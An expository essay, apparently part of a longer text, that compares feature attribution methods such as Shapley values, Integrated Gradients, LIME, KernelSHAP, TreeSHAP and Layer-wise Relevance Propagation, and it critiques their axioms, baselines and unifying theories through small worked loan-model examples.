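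Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value can disagree. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of x1 and x2, where x1 is 1, x2 is 3, and the baseline is zero for both. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x1, because x1 is the smaller input all along the straight line from the baseline to the inputs. The Shapley value gives each input half the credit, because neither can raise the output alone. Sundararajan and colleagues considered a preference for either result somewhat subjective.

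Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, identified the axioms that separate them. Both methods satisfy linearity, symmetry and the rule about unused inputs, and neither changes its scores when we switch a feature from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Two further axioms each single out one method:

- Suppose the output never falls when a feature rises. If we require that the feature's score then never falls as its value rises, only the Shapley value with a fixed baseline remains.
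- Suppose the model depends only on the sum of its inputs and the baseline is zero. If we require scores in proportion to the inputs, only Integrated Gradients remains.

The function (x1 + x2)³ outputs 216 at (5, 1). Integrated Gradients divides this into 180 for x1 and 36 for x2, while the Shapley value gives 170 and 46. Each is the only method that satisfies its own axioms, so a uniqueness proof isn't enough to choose between them.

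### Choosing the baseline

Both methods also need a baseline, which the axioms don't specify. As in the first section, moving the product model's baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0) changes the scores from 1/2 each to 0 and 1. Shapley and Integrated Gradients give identical scores for each baseline, and both sets of scores satisfy completeness.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and gives an output near zero. For pictures, a black image and an image of random noise both qualify. They suggest black partly because it may show edges more cleanly. Springenberg and colleagues gave much the same reason for guided backpropagation, and here it supports one step of a method that otherwise follows from axioms. The choice of baseline affects the scores because the formula multiplies by the difference between input and baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel always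 scores zero, even if the network recognises an object by its dark outline.

Users can have better reasons for choosing a baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that a refused loan applicant may want a baseline that matches her on everything she can't change, such as her age. Those features then score zero, and all the credit goes to features she can change. She can ask for this comparison before anyone computes a score.

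### Replacing a chosen kernel with a derived one

LIME and KernelSHAP both fit a linear model to the AI model's outputs for altered copies of the input. For LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues chose to weight each copy by exp(−D²/σ²), a function called the kernel, where D is the copy's distance from the original and σ is the kernel's width. The weight falls as more features change, but other decreasing functions would seem just as reasonable.

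In the kernel that Lundberg and Lee derived from the Shapley value, a copy that keeps s of M features must have the weight

(M − 1) ÷ [ (number of groups of size s) × s × (M − s) ]

With four features, the four groups of size 1 each get a weight of 3 ÷ (4 × 1 × 3) = 0.25. The six groups of size 2 each get 3 ÷ (6 × 2 × 2) = 0.125, and the four groups of size 3 each get 0.25. The table compares these weights with LIME's at two widths, with D² set to the number of features switched off.

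| Features kept, of four | Derived weight | LIME, width 1 | LIME, width 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.14 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.78 |

The derived weights are high for copies that keep very few features or nearly all of them. A copy that keeps only income shows what income does alone, and a copy that lacks only income shows what it adds to everything else. LIME gives little weight to the copy with income alone, because it is far from the original. For the empty copy and the full one, the derived formula divides by zero, so the weight is infinite. This forces the linear model to match the true output at both points, which makes the scores complete, meaning that they sum to the difference between the two outputs.

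For the product model, KernelSHAP must match the output at (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the two scores add up to 1. The other two copies both have an output of 0, so the best fit gives each input 1/2. LIME's regression, without a complexity penalty, gives each input 0.73 at width 1 and 0.56 at width 2. The scores approach 1 each as the width shrinks towards zero, the same as gradient times input, and 1/2 each as it grows. A user can therefore get any score between 1/2 and 1 by changing the width, which has no correct value. At the point being explained, where the true output is 1, LIME's linear model gives 0.93 at width 1 and 0.81 at width 2. *OptiLIME* (2020) also reports a worse fit at larger widths in its experiments, along with more stable scores.

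Lundberg and Lee claimed that their three requirements single out the Shapley value without a symmetry condition. Sundararajan and Najmi showed that they don't. If f = x1·x2·x3, every input is 1, the baseline is all zeros, and the features are always added in the order 1, 2, 3, then the third feature gets all the credit. This lopsided rule meets all three requirements. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) repairs the theorem by adding a symmetry condition. The formula is unchanged, and few users would object to the extra condition, but by then people had for years treated the original proof as a reason to trust SHAP, the family of methods and software that includes KernelSHAP.

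Shortcuts for computing Shapley values can also lose the guarantee that the axioms provide. DeepSHAP applies the Shapley calculation layer by layer instead of to the whole network. If a network computes x1·x2 first and then multiplies by x3, DeepSHAP gives x3 a score of 1/2 and the others 1/4 each. If the network multiplies x2 and x3 first, x1 gets the 1/2 instead. Both networks compute the same function, and the Shapley values for the whole network are 1/3 each.

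### An exact calculation for trees

TreeSHAP, developed by Lundberg and colleagues, does not need a shortcut of this kind. To find v(S), the algorithm runs the applicant's data through the tree. At a split on a feature in S, it follows the branch that matches her value. At a split on an absent feature, it follows both branches and averages the results, weighting each branch by the number of training cases that went that way.

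This is how cough gets 30 points in version A of the disease model from the first section, where the four combinations of symptoms are equally common. The average risk is 20 when neither symptom is known, 40 when one is known to be present, and 80 when both are. Cough therefore adds 20 if it is learned first and 40 if it is learned second, which average to 30.

With 100 features, doing this separately for every group would multiply the work by a number with 31 digits. TreeSHAP instead goes down each tree once, tracking what fraction of the groups of each size would reach each leaf. It tracks each size separately because the Shapley weights depend on size. This replaces the 31-digit factor with the square of the tree's depth, which is 100 for a tree of depth ten. For a model that sums many trees, TreeSHAP adds up the scores from each tree, which gives the right total because Shapley values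 are linear.

KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP use the same Shapley formula, but they can give different scores for the same tree. They handle absent features differently, and neither procedure follows from Shapley's axioms. KernelSHAP fills in absent features as if all features were independent, while the original TreeSHAP uses the training cases that reached each branch, so it captures some of the correlations between features.

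### What it means for a feature to be absent

Most models can't run with an input missing, so every method needs a rule for filling it in. *InstaSHAP* (2025) lists three popular rules. The *baseline* rule inserts a fixed reference value. The *interventional* (or marginal) rule inserts values drawn at random from the data, regardless of the features that are present. The *conditional* rule inserts only values that are plausible given those features.

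Suppose the bank's data record each applicant's income twice, in pounds (x1) and in euros (x2), and the model uses only the pounds column, so f = x1. The columns are rescaled to be exact copies, with an average of 0 and a value of 1 for this applicant.

Under the conditional rule, either column reveals the other. Whichever joins first raises the expected output from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing, so each scores 1/2. Under the interventional rule, knowing the euros column doesn't change the expected output, because the program still fills in the pounds column at random, so the pounds column scores 1 and the euros column scores 0.

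Both results satisfy all of Shapley's axioms. The null-player axiom requires zero credit only for a column that adds nothing in the game v. Under the conditional rule, the euros column does add something in that game, even though the model never uses it. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of its ten features. With the conditional rule, the other seven also got nonzero scores.

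Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for the interventional rule on causal grounds. They reason that to find out what an input does to a model, we should set its value ourselves, which breaks its correlations with the other inputs, and watch the output. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with the conditional rule, and their program used the interventional one only as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues conclude that SHAP should have been defined with the interventional rule.

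Supporters of the conditional rule object that the interventional rule runs the model on inputs that could never occur. *shapr* (2025), which describes software for conditional Shapley values, warns that this gives misleading conclusions when features depend strongly on one another. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, explain that a model learns little about impossible inputs, so its behaviour on them is close to arbitrary. They cite work by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate against real people but behave fairly on the artificial inputs KernelSHAP uses, so the resulting explanations made the models look fair.

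Although Shapley values have a uniqueness proof, the conditional rule has a free parameter of its own. It requires an estimate of how the features depend on one another, and *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that this dependence is usually unknown. The obvious estimate averages the model's output over past applicants who share the known values. If nobody else has the applicant's exact income, age or debt, any one of these features identifies her, and each gets the same score whatever the model does with it. When Sundararajan and Najmi counted near matches as matches, the scores changed with how near a match had to be, just as LIME's scores change with its kernel width.

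The scores would depend on which columns we count as features even if the estimates were perfect. In the earlier product model, if x1 and x2 are independent and equally likely to be 1 or −1, each scores 1/2 at (1, 1). If we add a third column that copies x2, Kumar and colleagues' formulas for a redundant feature give x1 a score of 2/3, and x2 and its copy 1/6 each. The extra column adds no information, but it makes x1 seem four times as important as x2.

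*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), by researchers behind SHAP, replied that neither rule is right in general, since the interventional rule is faithful to the model and the conditional rule to the data. I think this is the best available answer, because the two rules answer different questions. A developer who wants to know which columns the bank's model uses needs the interventional rule. An auditor who suspects that the model uses postcode as a stand-in for ethnicity needs the conditional rule if ethnicity is not an input, because only that rule can give ethnicity any credit. But it gives ethnicity credit whenever ethnicity correlates with something the model uses, so the score can't prove intent by the bank. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) computes both versions on US census data for a tool that looks for unequal treatment, which seems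 sensible when nobody has decided beforehand which question to answer.

### Do the axioms suit explanation?

Shapley's axioms describe a fair way to divide a payoff. An explanation has a different purpose, and Kumar and colleagues doubt that it should have to satisfy linearity in particular. They quote a game-theory textbook that describes the additive part of linearity as "mathematically convenient" and less innocent than the other axioms. Without additivity, a method could divide the output equally among all features that affect it and still satisfy the remaining axioms.

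Linearity works well for a model that adds up separate effects. If the features are independent, each feature's score is its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is how most people already read such a model. When effects interact, the scores don't show how. The following three models all output 1 at (1, 1) and 0 at (0, 0), and both the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients give every input a score of 1/2.

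| Model | Score of each input | Output if x2 goes back to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| (x1 + x2) ÷ 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x1·x2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| x1 + x2 − x1·x2 | 1/2 | 1 |

An applicant who sees a score of 1/2 can't tell whether losing x2 would cost her half the output, all of it or nothing.

*Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026) attributes this kind of loss to linearity. It proves that, with three or more features, altering a game can change which order of adding features raises the output fastest while leaving every Shapley value the same. But some loss is unavoidable whichever axioms a method uses, because a game with ten features has 1,023 separate payoffs and ten scores cannot preserve them all.

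Kumar and colleagues also show that a positive score doesn't indicate how to change a feature to raise the output. Suppose a model's output is 2 − (x − 1)², where x has mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is 0. Someone with x = 1 gets an output of 2, so x, the only feature, gets a score of +2. Raising x would still lower her output, because 2 is the maximum.

Lundberg and Lee supported the axioms with evidence that people divide credit in a similar way. They asked 52 people to divide a $5 profit among three men who had scored 5, 4 and 0, where the highest score set the profit. SHAP gives the Shapley shares of $3, $2 and nothing, and the participants' answers agreed with these much better than with the shares from LIME or DeepLIFT. Integrated Gradients, starting from zeros, would give the first man all $5. But the participants were dividing money, the problem Shapley's axioms were made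 for, so their answers are weak evidence that the same division helps anyone understand a refused loan.

### Shapley scores and guaranteed outcomes

Joao Marques-Silva, Xuanxiang Huang and colleagues have made a more direct criticism, which starts from logic instead of game theory. Some sets of feature values guarantee a model's prediction, whatever values the other features have. Such a set is minimal if removing anything from it would lose the guarantee. A feature is *relevant* if it appears in at least one minimal set, and *irrelevant* otherwise.

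Exact Shapley scores can be zero for a feature that determines a prediction and nonzero for one that is irrelevant to it. Suppose a bank charges customers with a guarantor £1 a month. Without a guarantor, existing customers pay nothing and new customers pay £4. The four combinations of guarantor and customer status are equally common, so the average fee is £1.50. An existing customer with a guarantor pays £1. Having a guarantor is enough to fix her fee at £1, so being an existing customer is irrelevant. Yet the Shapley scores are 0 for having a guarantor and −£0.50 for being an existing customer.

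We can compute every average in this small case exactly, so the problem doesn't come from estimation error. It can also arise without unusual fees. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for yes-or-no functions with any number of variables, irrelevant features can get more importance than relevant ones. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) gives a decision tree in which an irrelevant feature has the largest score in absolute value.

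An obvious reply is that relevance and Shapley scores measure different things. In the example, the guarantor lowers the fee from £4 to £1 for a new customer and raises it from nothing to £1 for an existing one, and these effects cancel out to give a score of 0. That score is a fair answer to "what moved her fee away from the average?" but not to "what settled her fee?" *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) considers this reply and rejects it because supporters had claimed more for Shapley scores. An influential 2010 paper by Štrumbelj and Kononenko presented the null-player axiom as ensuring that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0.

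The theorem still holds, because being an existing customer changes some of the averages that make up the game. But the plain-language version was too strong, because most readers would take "no influence on the prediction" to mean no influence on this customer's prediction.

The critics later kept Shapley's formula but replaced the game, v. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) traces the faults to the choice of v, and *The Explanation Game* (2025) likewise attributes them solely to that choice. Its replacement assigns a group of features 1 if the group guarantees the prediction and 0 if it doesn't. For the bank's fee, this gives the guarantor a score of 1 and the other feature a score of 0. The scores are at least as hard to calculate as before.

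*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) turns the lesson into requirements for v. Among them are that a feature should score zero if and only if it is irrelevant, and that the method should work for predictions that aren't numbers. If a model sorts applicants into "refuse", "refer" and "approve", somebody has to assign numbers to these categories before the usual method can average them, and choosing different numbers can change the features' scores. The bank's repayment model avoids this problem because its output is already a probability.

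### What a uniqueness theorem certifies

A bad method can have the same link to Shapley's theorem as a good one. For example, let v(S) be the total number of letters in the names of the features in S. Income then scores 6 and age scores 3. These are the only scores that satisfy efficiency, symmetry, linearity and the null-player axiom, but they have nothing to do with the model.

*Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) states that the usual axioms govern only how a method combines the values of v and can't correct a badly chosen v. It describes the choice of v as the most important decision in feature attribution. It keeps efficiency as the critical axiom because efficiency ties the scores to a quantity the user cares about.

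A theorem can cover more of the method if its axioms apply to the model itself, as in Sundararajan and Najmi's result for the Shapley value with a fixed baseline. A feature the model never uses scores zero, and the user has to supply the baseline explicitly. The theorem doesn't establish which baseline is right, or whether anyone can use the scores to predict the model's behaviour. Later theorems show that complete and linear methods can fail at such predictions, and Integrated Gradients has done poorly in some tests that retrain the model.

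The proof is still useful because it limits what people can disagree about. Unless they blame sampling error, people who dislike a KernelSHAP score have to reject an axiom, the rule for absent features, or the background data, and they can give a reason for doing so, whereas people who dislike a LIME score can simply try another kernel width.

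## Theories attached to methods after the fact

Most explanation methods started from a plausible idea rather than from axioms. Someone tried, for example, covering part of a picture and watching the output, and it worked well enough to publish. Theorists later looked for and found several general frameworks that include such methods as special cases. The largest frameworks cover more than a dozen methods each.

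A theory developed after a method can still be correct. But someone who already knows the method can choose assumptions that fit it, much as defenders of a failing theory can add an assumption to account for an observation that contradicts it. We therefore need a way to tell whether such a theory supports the method or merely redescribes it.

### Methods that remove features

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 methods that all simulate removing features and measure what changes. It defines each method by three choices: how the method removes features, which behaviour of the model it studies, and how it summarises the results.

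Suppose an analyst wants to know how income affects the bank's model. She can replace incomes with zero, draw values at random from other applicants, or train a new model without the income column. She can study the model's output of 45% for one applicant, or its error over all applicants. She can measure the effect of removing income alone, or average over many combinations of removed features. Six of the methods make these choices as follows.

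| Method | Replacement for a missing feature | Behaviour studied | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Zero | One prediction | Change when only this feature is missing |
| RISE | Zero | One prediction | Average output when this feature is present |
| LIME for tables | Values from a chosen distribution | One prediction | Coefficients of a linear model |
| KernelSHAP | Random values from background data | One prediction | Shapley value |
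| Permutation test | Random values from the data | Error over a data set | Change when only this feature is missing |
| SAGE | Values plausible given the other features | Error over a data set | Shapley value |

The behaviour under study determines what the scores measure. The permutation test shuffles the income column and measures how much the model's errors grow. Income could lower one applicant's estimate by 30 points and still add nothing to the model's accuracy, if it makes estimates worse as often as it makes them better.

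The choice of summary matters just as much. For the product model f = x1·x2 at (1, 1), with features removed by setting them to zero, the output is 1 with both features and 0 otherwise. Occlusion gives each feature a score of 1, because removing either one lowers the output from 1 to 0. The Shapley value gives each 1/2. RISE scores a feature by averaging the output over random masks that keep it. If every mask is equally likely, RISE also gives each feature 1/2, the average of 0 and 1.

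The model f = x1 ignores its second input, x2. Occlusion and the Shapley value both give x2 a score of 0, but RISE gives it 1/2, because x1 is present in half of the masks that keep x2. RISE ranks x1 first, with a score of 1, and people use RISE to rank the regions of a picture. But anyone who reads its scores as contributions will credit an input that the model never uses. Covert and colleagues' framework includes RISE and the Shapley value on equal terms.

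The framework is useful because it shows where two methods differ. Covert and colleagues describe many of the differences as minor and interchangeable, and they built and compared more than 60 new methods by mixing the three choices. The framework doesn't settle which choices are best. Covert and colleagues do argue for filling in missing features with values that are plausible given the other features, because they say no other rule is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. That argument rests on probability theory, not on the fact that all 26 methods remove features, and it doesn't weaken Janzing and colleagues' causal argument for the interventional rule.

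### Methods that approximate the model nearby

Removal doesn't cover methods that use gradients. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, found a description that covers eight methods of both kinds. Each one replaces the model f with a simple model g that matches it as closely as possible in some neighbourhood of the input:

g = the simple model with the smallest average loss(f, g) over the neighbourhood

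For all eight methods, g is linear and its coefficients are the explanation. The methods differ in the neighbourhood and in the loss, which measures the mismatch between f and g. Squared error compares the models' outputs, while gradient matching compares their slopes. Because g is linear, its slope is the same everywhere. The constant that minimises the squared distance to a set of numbers is their average, so gradient matching leads to methods that average the gradients of f.

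| Neighbourhood | Squared error | Gradient matching |
|---|---|---|
| The input plus random noise | C-LIME | SmoothGrad, which becomes the plain gradient as the noise shrinks |
| The input scaled down by a random factor | | Integrated Gradients, which becomes gradient times input as the factor nears 1 |
| The input with some features set to zero | LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion | |

C-LIME is a version of LIME that adds small continuous noise instead of switching features off, and SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. The three methods in the bottom row differ only in how they weight each combination of missing features.

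Han and colleagues use this description to prove a *no-free-lunch theorem*, which states that no explanation can be accurate in every neighbourhood unless the model is as simple as the explanation. An example is the model that levels off, whose output equals x from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 from there to x = 2. The line g = x matches the model exactly near 0 but is wrong by 1 at x = 2. A flat line at 1 matches it exactly near 2 but is wrong by 1 at x = 0. The straight line with the smallest maximum error is g = 0.25 + 0.5x, which is wrong by 0.25 at 0, 1 and 2. Every straight line is therefore wrong by at least 0.25 at some point, and we can choose a neighbourhood that includes that point.

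The general proof works the same way. It defines the distance between f and the class of simple models as the smallest worst-case loss that any of them achieves. Every explanation must then have a loss at least that large somewhere.

The theorem is correct but weaker than its name suggests. The neighbourhood where an explanation fails may be far from the applicant, where nobody meant to use it. The theorem does rule out searching for the best explanation without first saying where it should hold. For LIME, this confirms that the user must supply the kernel width. Other negative results go further. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that we can learn nothing definite about a model from a single local explanation unless we can assume that the model is simple or the explanation is stable.

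Han and colleagues also propose a test for choosing between methods. If the model is linear, a linear explanation should recover it. Suppose a bank's scoring model adds 2 points for every £1,000 of income, and an applicant earns £30,000. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME return 2, the model's coefficient. The other five methods, with a baseline of zero, return 60, the coefficient times her income in thousands of pounds. Han and colleagues count this as a failure for continuous data such as income. They suggest leaving the multiplication by the input out of Integrated Gradients.

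That change would break completeness, because her income adds 60 points to the output and a complete method must attribute all 60 to it. Integrated Gradients therefore has two theories that conflict over one of its steps. Both numbers are correct, since 2 is the effect of another £1,000 and 60 is the effect of all her income. We can't tell which of these the applicant wants to know from the fact that the method is a case of local approximation.

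The recovery test also shows that methods that only switch features on and off can miss what happens between those two settings. Suppose f = sin(πx) and x is 1. The output is 0 at both x = 0 and x = 1, so occlusion, LIME and KernelSHAP all give x a score of zero, although the output rises to 1 halfway between. Even a simple model of the right form couldn't recover the wave from those two points.

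If methods differ mainly in their neighbourhoods, as the framework implies, each should do best in a test that alters inputs the way the method does. Han and colleagues checked this by training a neural network to predict life expectancy from World Health Organization data and explaining 100 of its predictions. They then altered the features that each method had ranked as least important, which should barely change the output. When they set these features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added random noise instead, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best. The way a test alters inputs therefore partly determines which method does best.

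### Methods that divide up Taylor effects

A third framework starts from the model's output instead of the method. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, use a Taylor expansion, which rewrites a smooth function as a sum of simple terms around a reference point, in this case the baseline. Some terms involve a single feature, and their sum for that feature is its *independent effect*. Others involve several features at once, and these make up the *interaction effects*:

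output = output at the baseline + all independent effects + all interaction effects

Each attribution method then amounts to a rule for dividing the effects among the features. In one of Deng and colleagues' examples, a model recognises a study from the objects in a picture, and its output is 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book. If all three objects are present, the output is 5. The book has an independent effect of 3, and the three objects have an interaction effect of 2. The Shapley value splits the interaction equally, so the book gets 3⅔ and the desk and lamp get ⅔ each, which adds up to 5. Occlusion gives the whole interaction to every object involved, so the book gets 5 and the desk and lamp get 2 each, which adds up to 9.

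The product model f = x1·x2 at (1, 1) has no independent effects and one interaction, worth 1. Occlusion gives the full interaction to both x1 and x2, so it counts it twice. For f = x1 + x2 − x1·x2, where either input alone makes the output 1, the interaction is −1. Occlusion adds this −1 to each input's independent effect of 1, so both inputs score 0 although the output is 1.

The same analysis explains a disagreement from the previous section. For (x1 + x2)³ at (5, 1), Integrated Gradients gave x1 a score of 180 and the Shapley value gave it 170. The difference comes entirely from two interaction terms.

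| Term | Value | Integrated Gradients gives x1 | Shapley gives x1 | Occlusion gives x1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1³ | 125 | 125 | 125 | 125 |
| 3·x1²·x2 | 75 | 50 | 37.5 | 75 |
| 3·x1·x2² | 15 | 5 | 7.5 | 15 |
| x2³ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 216 | 180 | 170 | 215 |

Integrated Gradients splits each term in proportion to the powers of its variables, so x1 gets two thirds of a term that contains x1²·x2. The Shapley value ignores the powers and gives each variable half. Under occlusion x2 gets 91, so the two scores add up to 306, which is too high by 90, the combined size of the two interaction terms.

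Deng and colleagues propose three principles for dividing the effects:

- *Low approximation error*: a method should account for nearly all the effects. In their analysis, gradient times input, Grad-CAM and one form of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP-ε) use only the simplest terms and fail.
- *No allocation to unrelated variables*: only the features involved in an effect should get credit for it. Deep Taylor Decomposition and another form of LRP (LRP-αβ) fail, as does a version of occlusion that covers a patch of pixels and gives each pixel the effect of the whole patch.
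- *Complete allocation*: the shares of each effect should add up to that effect. Both versions of occlusion fail, along with a relative that averages over several replacement values.

By this count, eight of the fourteen methods break at least one principle. The SJTU XAI Lab, which published the journal version as *Unifying Fourteen Post-Hoc Attribution Methods With Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2024), counts seven on its website. It also describes the principles as a sanity check, which seems the right way to use them.

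The principles are too loose for more than that, because they don't restrict how an interaction is split among the inputs involved. In the product model, scores of 1/2 and 1/2 satisfy all three principles, but so do 1 and 0, or 0.9 and 0.1. DeepSHAP also satisfies all three, although its scores can depend on the order in which the network multiplies its inputs.

The mathematics doesn't determine the principles either. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*, a 2021 forerunner that also covers fourteen methods, uses the same Taylor expansion as the later paper but lists an unbiased choice of baseline as one of its three principles. The later list leaves this out and makes complete allocation a principle of its own.

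### Layer-wise Relevance Propagation

Three of the methods that fail these principles belong to one family, whose history shows how a theory added later can mislead. Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) in 2015. LRP treats the network's output as a quantity of relevance and passes it back layer by layer. Each unit divides its relevance among the units that feed it, until all of it has reached the pixels.

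This idea does not determine how a unit should divide its relevance. Take a ReLU unit that computes 3·x1 − x2 from two inputs, both equal to 1, so its output is 2. The basic rule, LRP-0, divides this in proportion to each input's contribution, giving x1 a score of 3 and x2 a score of −1. LRP-ε adds a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. The z⁺ rule counts only positive contributions, giving scores of 2 and 0. LRP-αβ weights positive and negative contributions separately, using two settings, and one choice of these settings gives the z⁺ rule. The LRP-0 and z⁺ scores both add up to 2, so we need some other reason to choose between the two rules.

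*Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015), by Grégoire Montavon and four colleagues, offered such a reason. All five had also worked on LRP. They used the Taylor formula that keeps only the slopes:

output ≈ output at a root point + sum of [ slope × (input − root point) ]

If the output at the root point is zero, the formula divides the whole output among the inputs, and each input's term is its score. In a deep network, a suitable root point is hard to find, and it may be visually indistinguishable from the original picture. Montavon and colleagues therefore took what they describe as a divide-and-conquer approach. They applied the formula to each layer separately, because the function connecting two neighbouring layers is much simpler than the whole network.

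For the unit above, the output reaches zero wherever 3·x1 = x2. Each LRP rule corresponds to a different root point on that line.

| Rule | Root point | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (0, 0) | 3 | −1 |
| Gamma rule, which favours positive contributions (γ = 1) | (0.2, 0.6) | 2.4 | −0.4 |
| z⁺ rule | (⅓, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| w² rule, which picks the nearest root point | (0.4, 1.2) | 1.8 | 0.2 |
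| No named rule | (1, 3) | 0 | 2 |

Input x2 lowers the unit's output, yet its score can be negative, zero or positive. In the last row it gets all the credit because, compared with (1, 3), x2 has fallen from 3 to 1, and that fall raised the output from 0 to 2. A root point plays the same role as a baseline. But a user of Integrated Gradients chooses one baseline for the whole image and can report it, while Deep Taylor needs a root point for every unit in every layer, and its rules determine these points without reporting them.

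Montavon and colleagues first recommended choosing rules by the range of values an input can take, which narrows the choice but does not determine it. In a 2019 overview, they recommended combining several rules, inspecting the network's layers, and asking people which kind of explanation they understand best. But a 2022 introduction to XAI methods, which Montavon's co-author Wojciech Samek helped write, praised LRP for "its theoretical underpinning making it a trustworthy and robust explanation method".

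### What Sixt and Landgraf found

Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, examined this theoretical basis, starting with its assumptions. A ReLU network computes a function made of flat pieces, called linear regions. Inside one region, the slopes are constant and the Taylor formula is exact. Outside it, the slopes can be quite different, so nothing limits the error. The root point must therefore lie in the same region as the input.

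Sixt and Landgraf proved that working layer by layer does not enlarge the permitted region. The LRP rules include no step that keeps root points inside it. To see how often root points fall outside, Sixt and Landgraf built a small three-layer network with random weights and compared the slopes at 1,000 inputs with the slopes at the corresponding root points. Each root point should have had the same slopes as its input, but for one of the rules, only 38.7% did. Almost 14% of that rule's root points gave the same network output as the original input, so they couldn't explain that output.

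This was an untrained toy network, so the percentages don't carry over to real networks. But one counterexample is enough to show that the rules can violate the assumption. Sixt and Landgraf expect larger networks to do worse, because the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth.

They then asked what the theory allows when its assumptions hold. There are two cases:

- *The root points stay fixed when the input changes slightly.* The calculation then reduces to the network's gradient times the distance from the root point. This is almost the same as gradient times input, which Montavon and colleagues had wanted to improve on because gradients are noisy.
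- *The root points move with the input.* The relevance scores of one layer are functions of that layer's input, and the next step takes their slopes. The speed at which the root points move then enters the result, and the theory places no limit on it.

Sixt and Landgraf conclude that someone could justify any explanation by choosing how the root points move. The theory would rule out some explanations if the root points were restricted, but the existing recommendations don't supply a restriction, and Sixt and Landgraf saw no way to repair the theory.

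The theory's lack of restriction matters in practice because it permits the z⁺ rule, which has a serious defect. Sixt, Maximilian Granz and Landgraf had shown in 2020 that explanations from this rule hardly depend on the network's later layers. The rule passes on only positive shares of relevance, and repeated division into positive shares evens out differences. Suppose every layer has two units. The first passes 80% of its relevance to the first unit below and 20% to the second, while the second passes 30% and 70%. After eight layers, the split is 60.2% to 39.8% if all the relevance starts at the first unit, and 59.8% to 40.2% if it all starts at the second. Explaining the same picture as "cat" or as "dog" would therefore give nearly identical scores.

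In 2022, Leila Arras and colleagues, including Samek, defended LRP after testing several methods on computer-generated scenes with questions such as what shape an object has. The z⁺ rule highlighted the right objects especially well, and they suggested that the defect might matter only in networks with very many layers. Sixt and Landgraf trained a network of the same design to 93.5% accuracy and compared 1,000 explanations of the right answer with explanations of a wrong answer and of a different question. The highlighted areas changed with the question but did not visibly change for the wrong answer. Sixt and Landgraf traced this to the network's design, which combines the question with every pair of locations in the picture at an early stage. The z⁺ rule can pick up the question there without reflecting what later layers do with it.

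This reply is convincing, and it shows how a good test result can support the wrong conclusion. If someone retrained only the last layers to answer "cube" instead of "sphere", the explanation would stay the same.

Using different rules for different layers avoids part of the problem. Kohlbrenner and colleagues (2020) used the z⁺ rule for the earlier layers of an image network and LRP-0 for the last ones, and their explanations did change with the class. According to Sixt and Landgraf, such explanations still do not depend on the later z⁺ layers. They also note that the mixture relies on the fact that image networks combine distant parts of a picture very little until the last layers. In our terms, the mixture is a scenario-specific repair. It may well be a good one, but the evidence for it comes from tests, not from Deep Taylor Decomposition.

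### Two checks for a late theory

This history raises two questions about any theory that someone attaches to an existing method. Does the method, as people run it, meet the theory's assumptions, and does the theory rule anything out?

Assumptions also limit Deng and colleagues' framework. A Taylor expansion needs a smooth function, and ReLU networks aren't smooth, so Deng and colleagues ran their numerical checks on networks with smooth units. For methods that pass scores back through the layers, such as DeepSHAP, their theorems cover one layer at a time, not the whole network.

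Their definition of an independent effect also doesn't match their theorem about gradient times input. The definition uses the slope at the baseline, while the theorem uses the slope at the input. For the product model with a baseline of zero, the slope is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. The definition implies that gradient times input should give both features 0 and miss the interaction, but the method gives both 1 and counts the interaction twice, as occlusion does.

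The separation of independent effects from interactions survives most of this. Deng and colleagues prove that their interaction effect equals a quantity from game theory, the Harsanyi dividend, which we can calculate from outputs alone. For the product model it is

f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0) = 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1

and no step requires a slope. The charge that occlusion counts interactions repeatedly therefore holds for ReLU networks as well.

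Local approximation has a smaller problem of the same kind. Han and colleagues require the model and its explanation to take the same inputs, but LIME fits its linear model to on/off inputs even when the bank's model takes an income in pounds. They say this is not true function approximation, although LIME is one of the eight methods their theory covers. They also recommend testing the simple model on altered copies of the input that weren't used to fit it, and they know of no LIME software that does this.

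The frameworks differ more in what they rule out. Deng and colleagues' general formula writes each score as a weighted sum of effects, and the weights can depend on the model and the input. If nothing else restricts the weights, any score fits. For example, suppose the only effect is an interaction between "income" and "age" worth 1. Scores that count the letters in each name, 6 and 3, fit the formula with weights of 6 and 3. The formula becomes informative only when someone derives the weights for a particular method or adds principles that restrict them.

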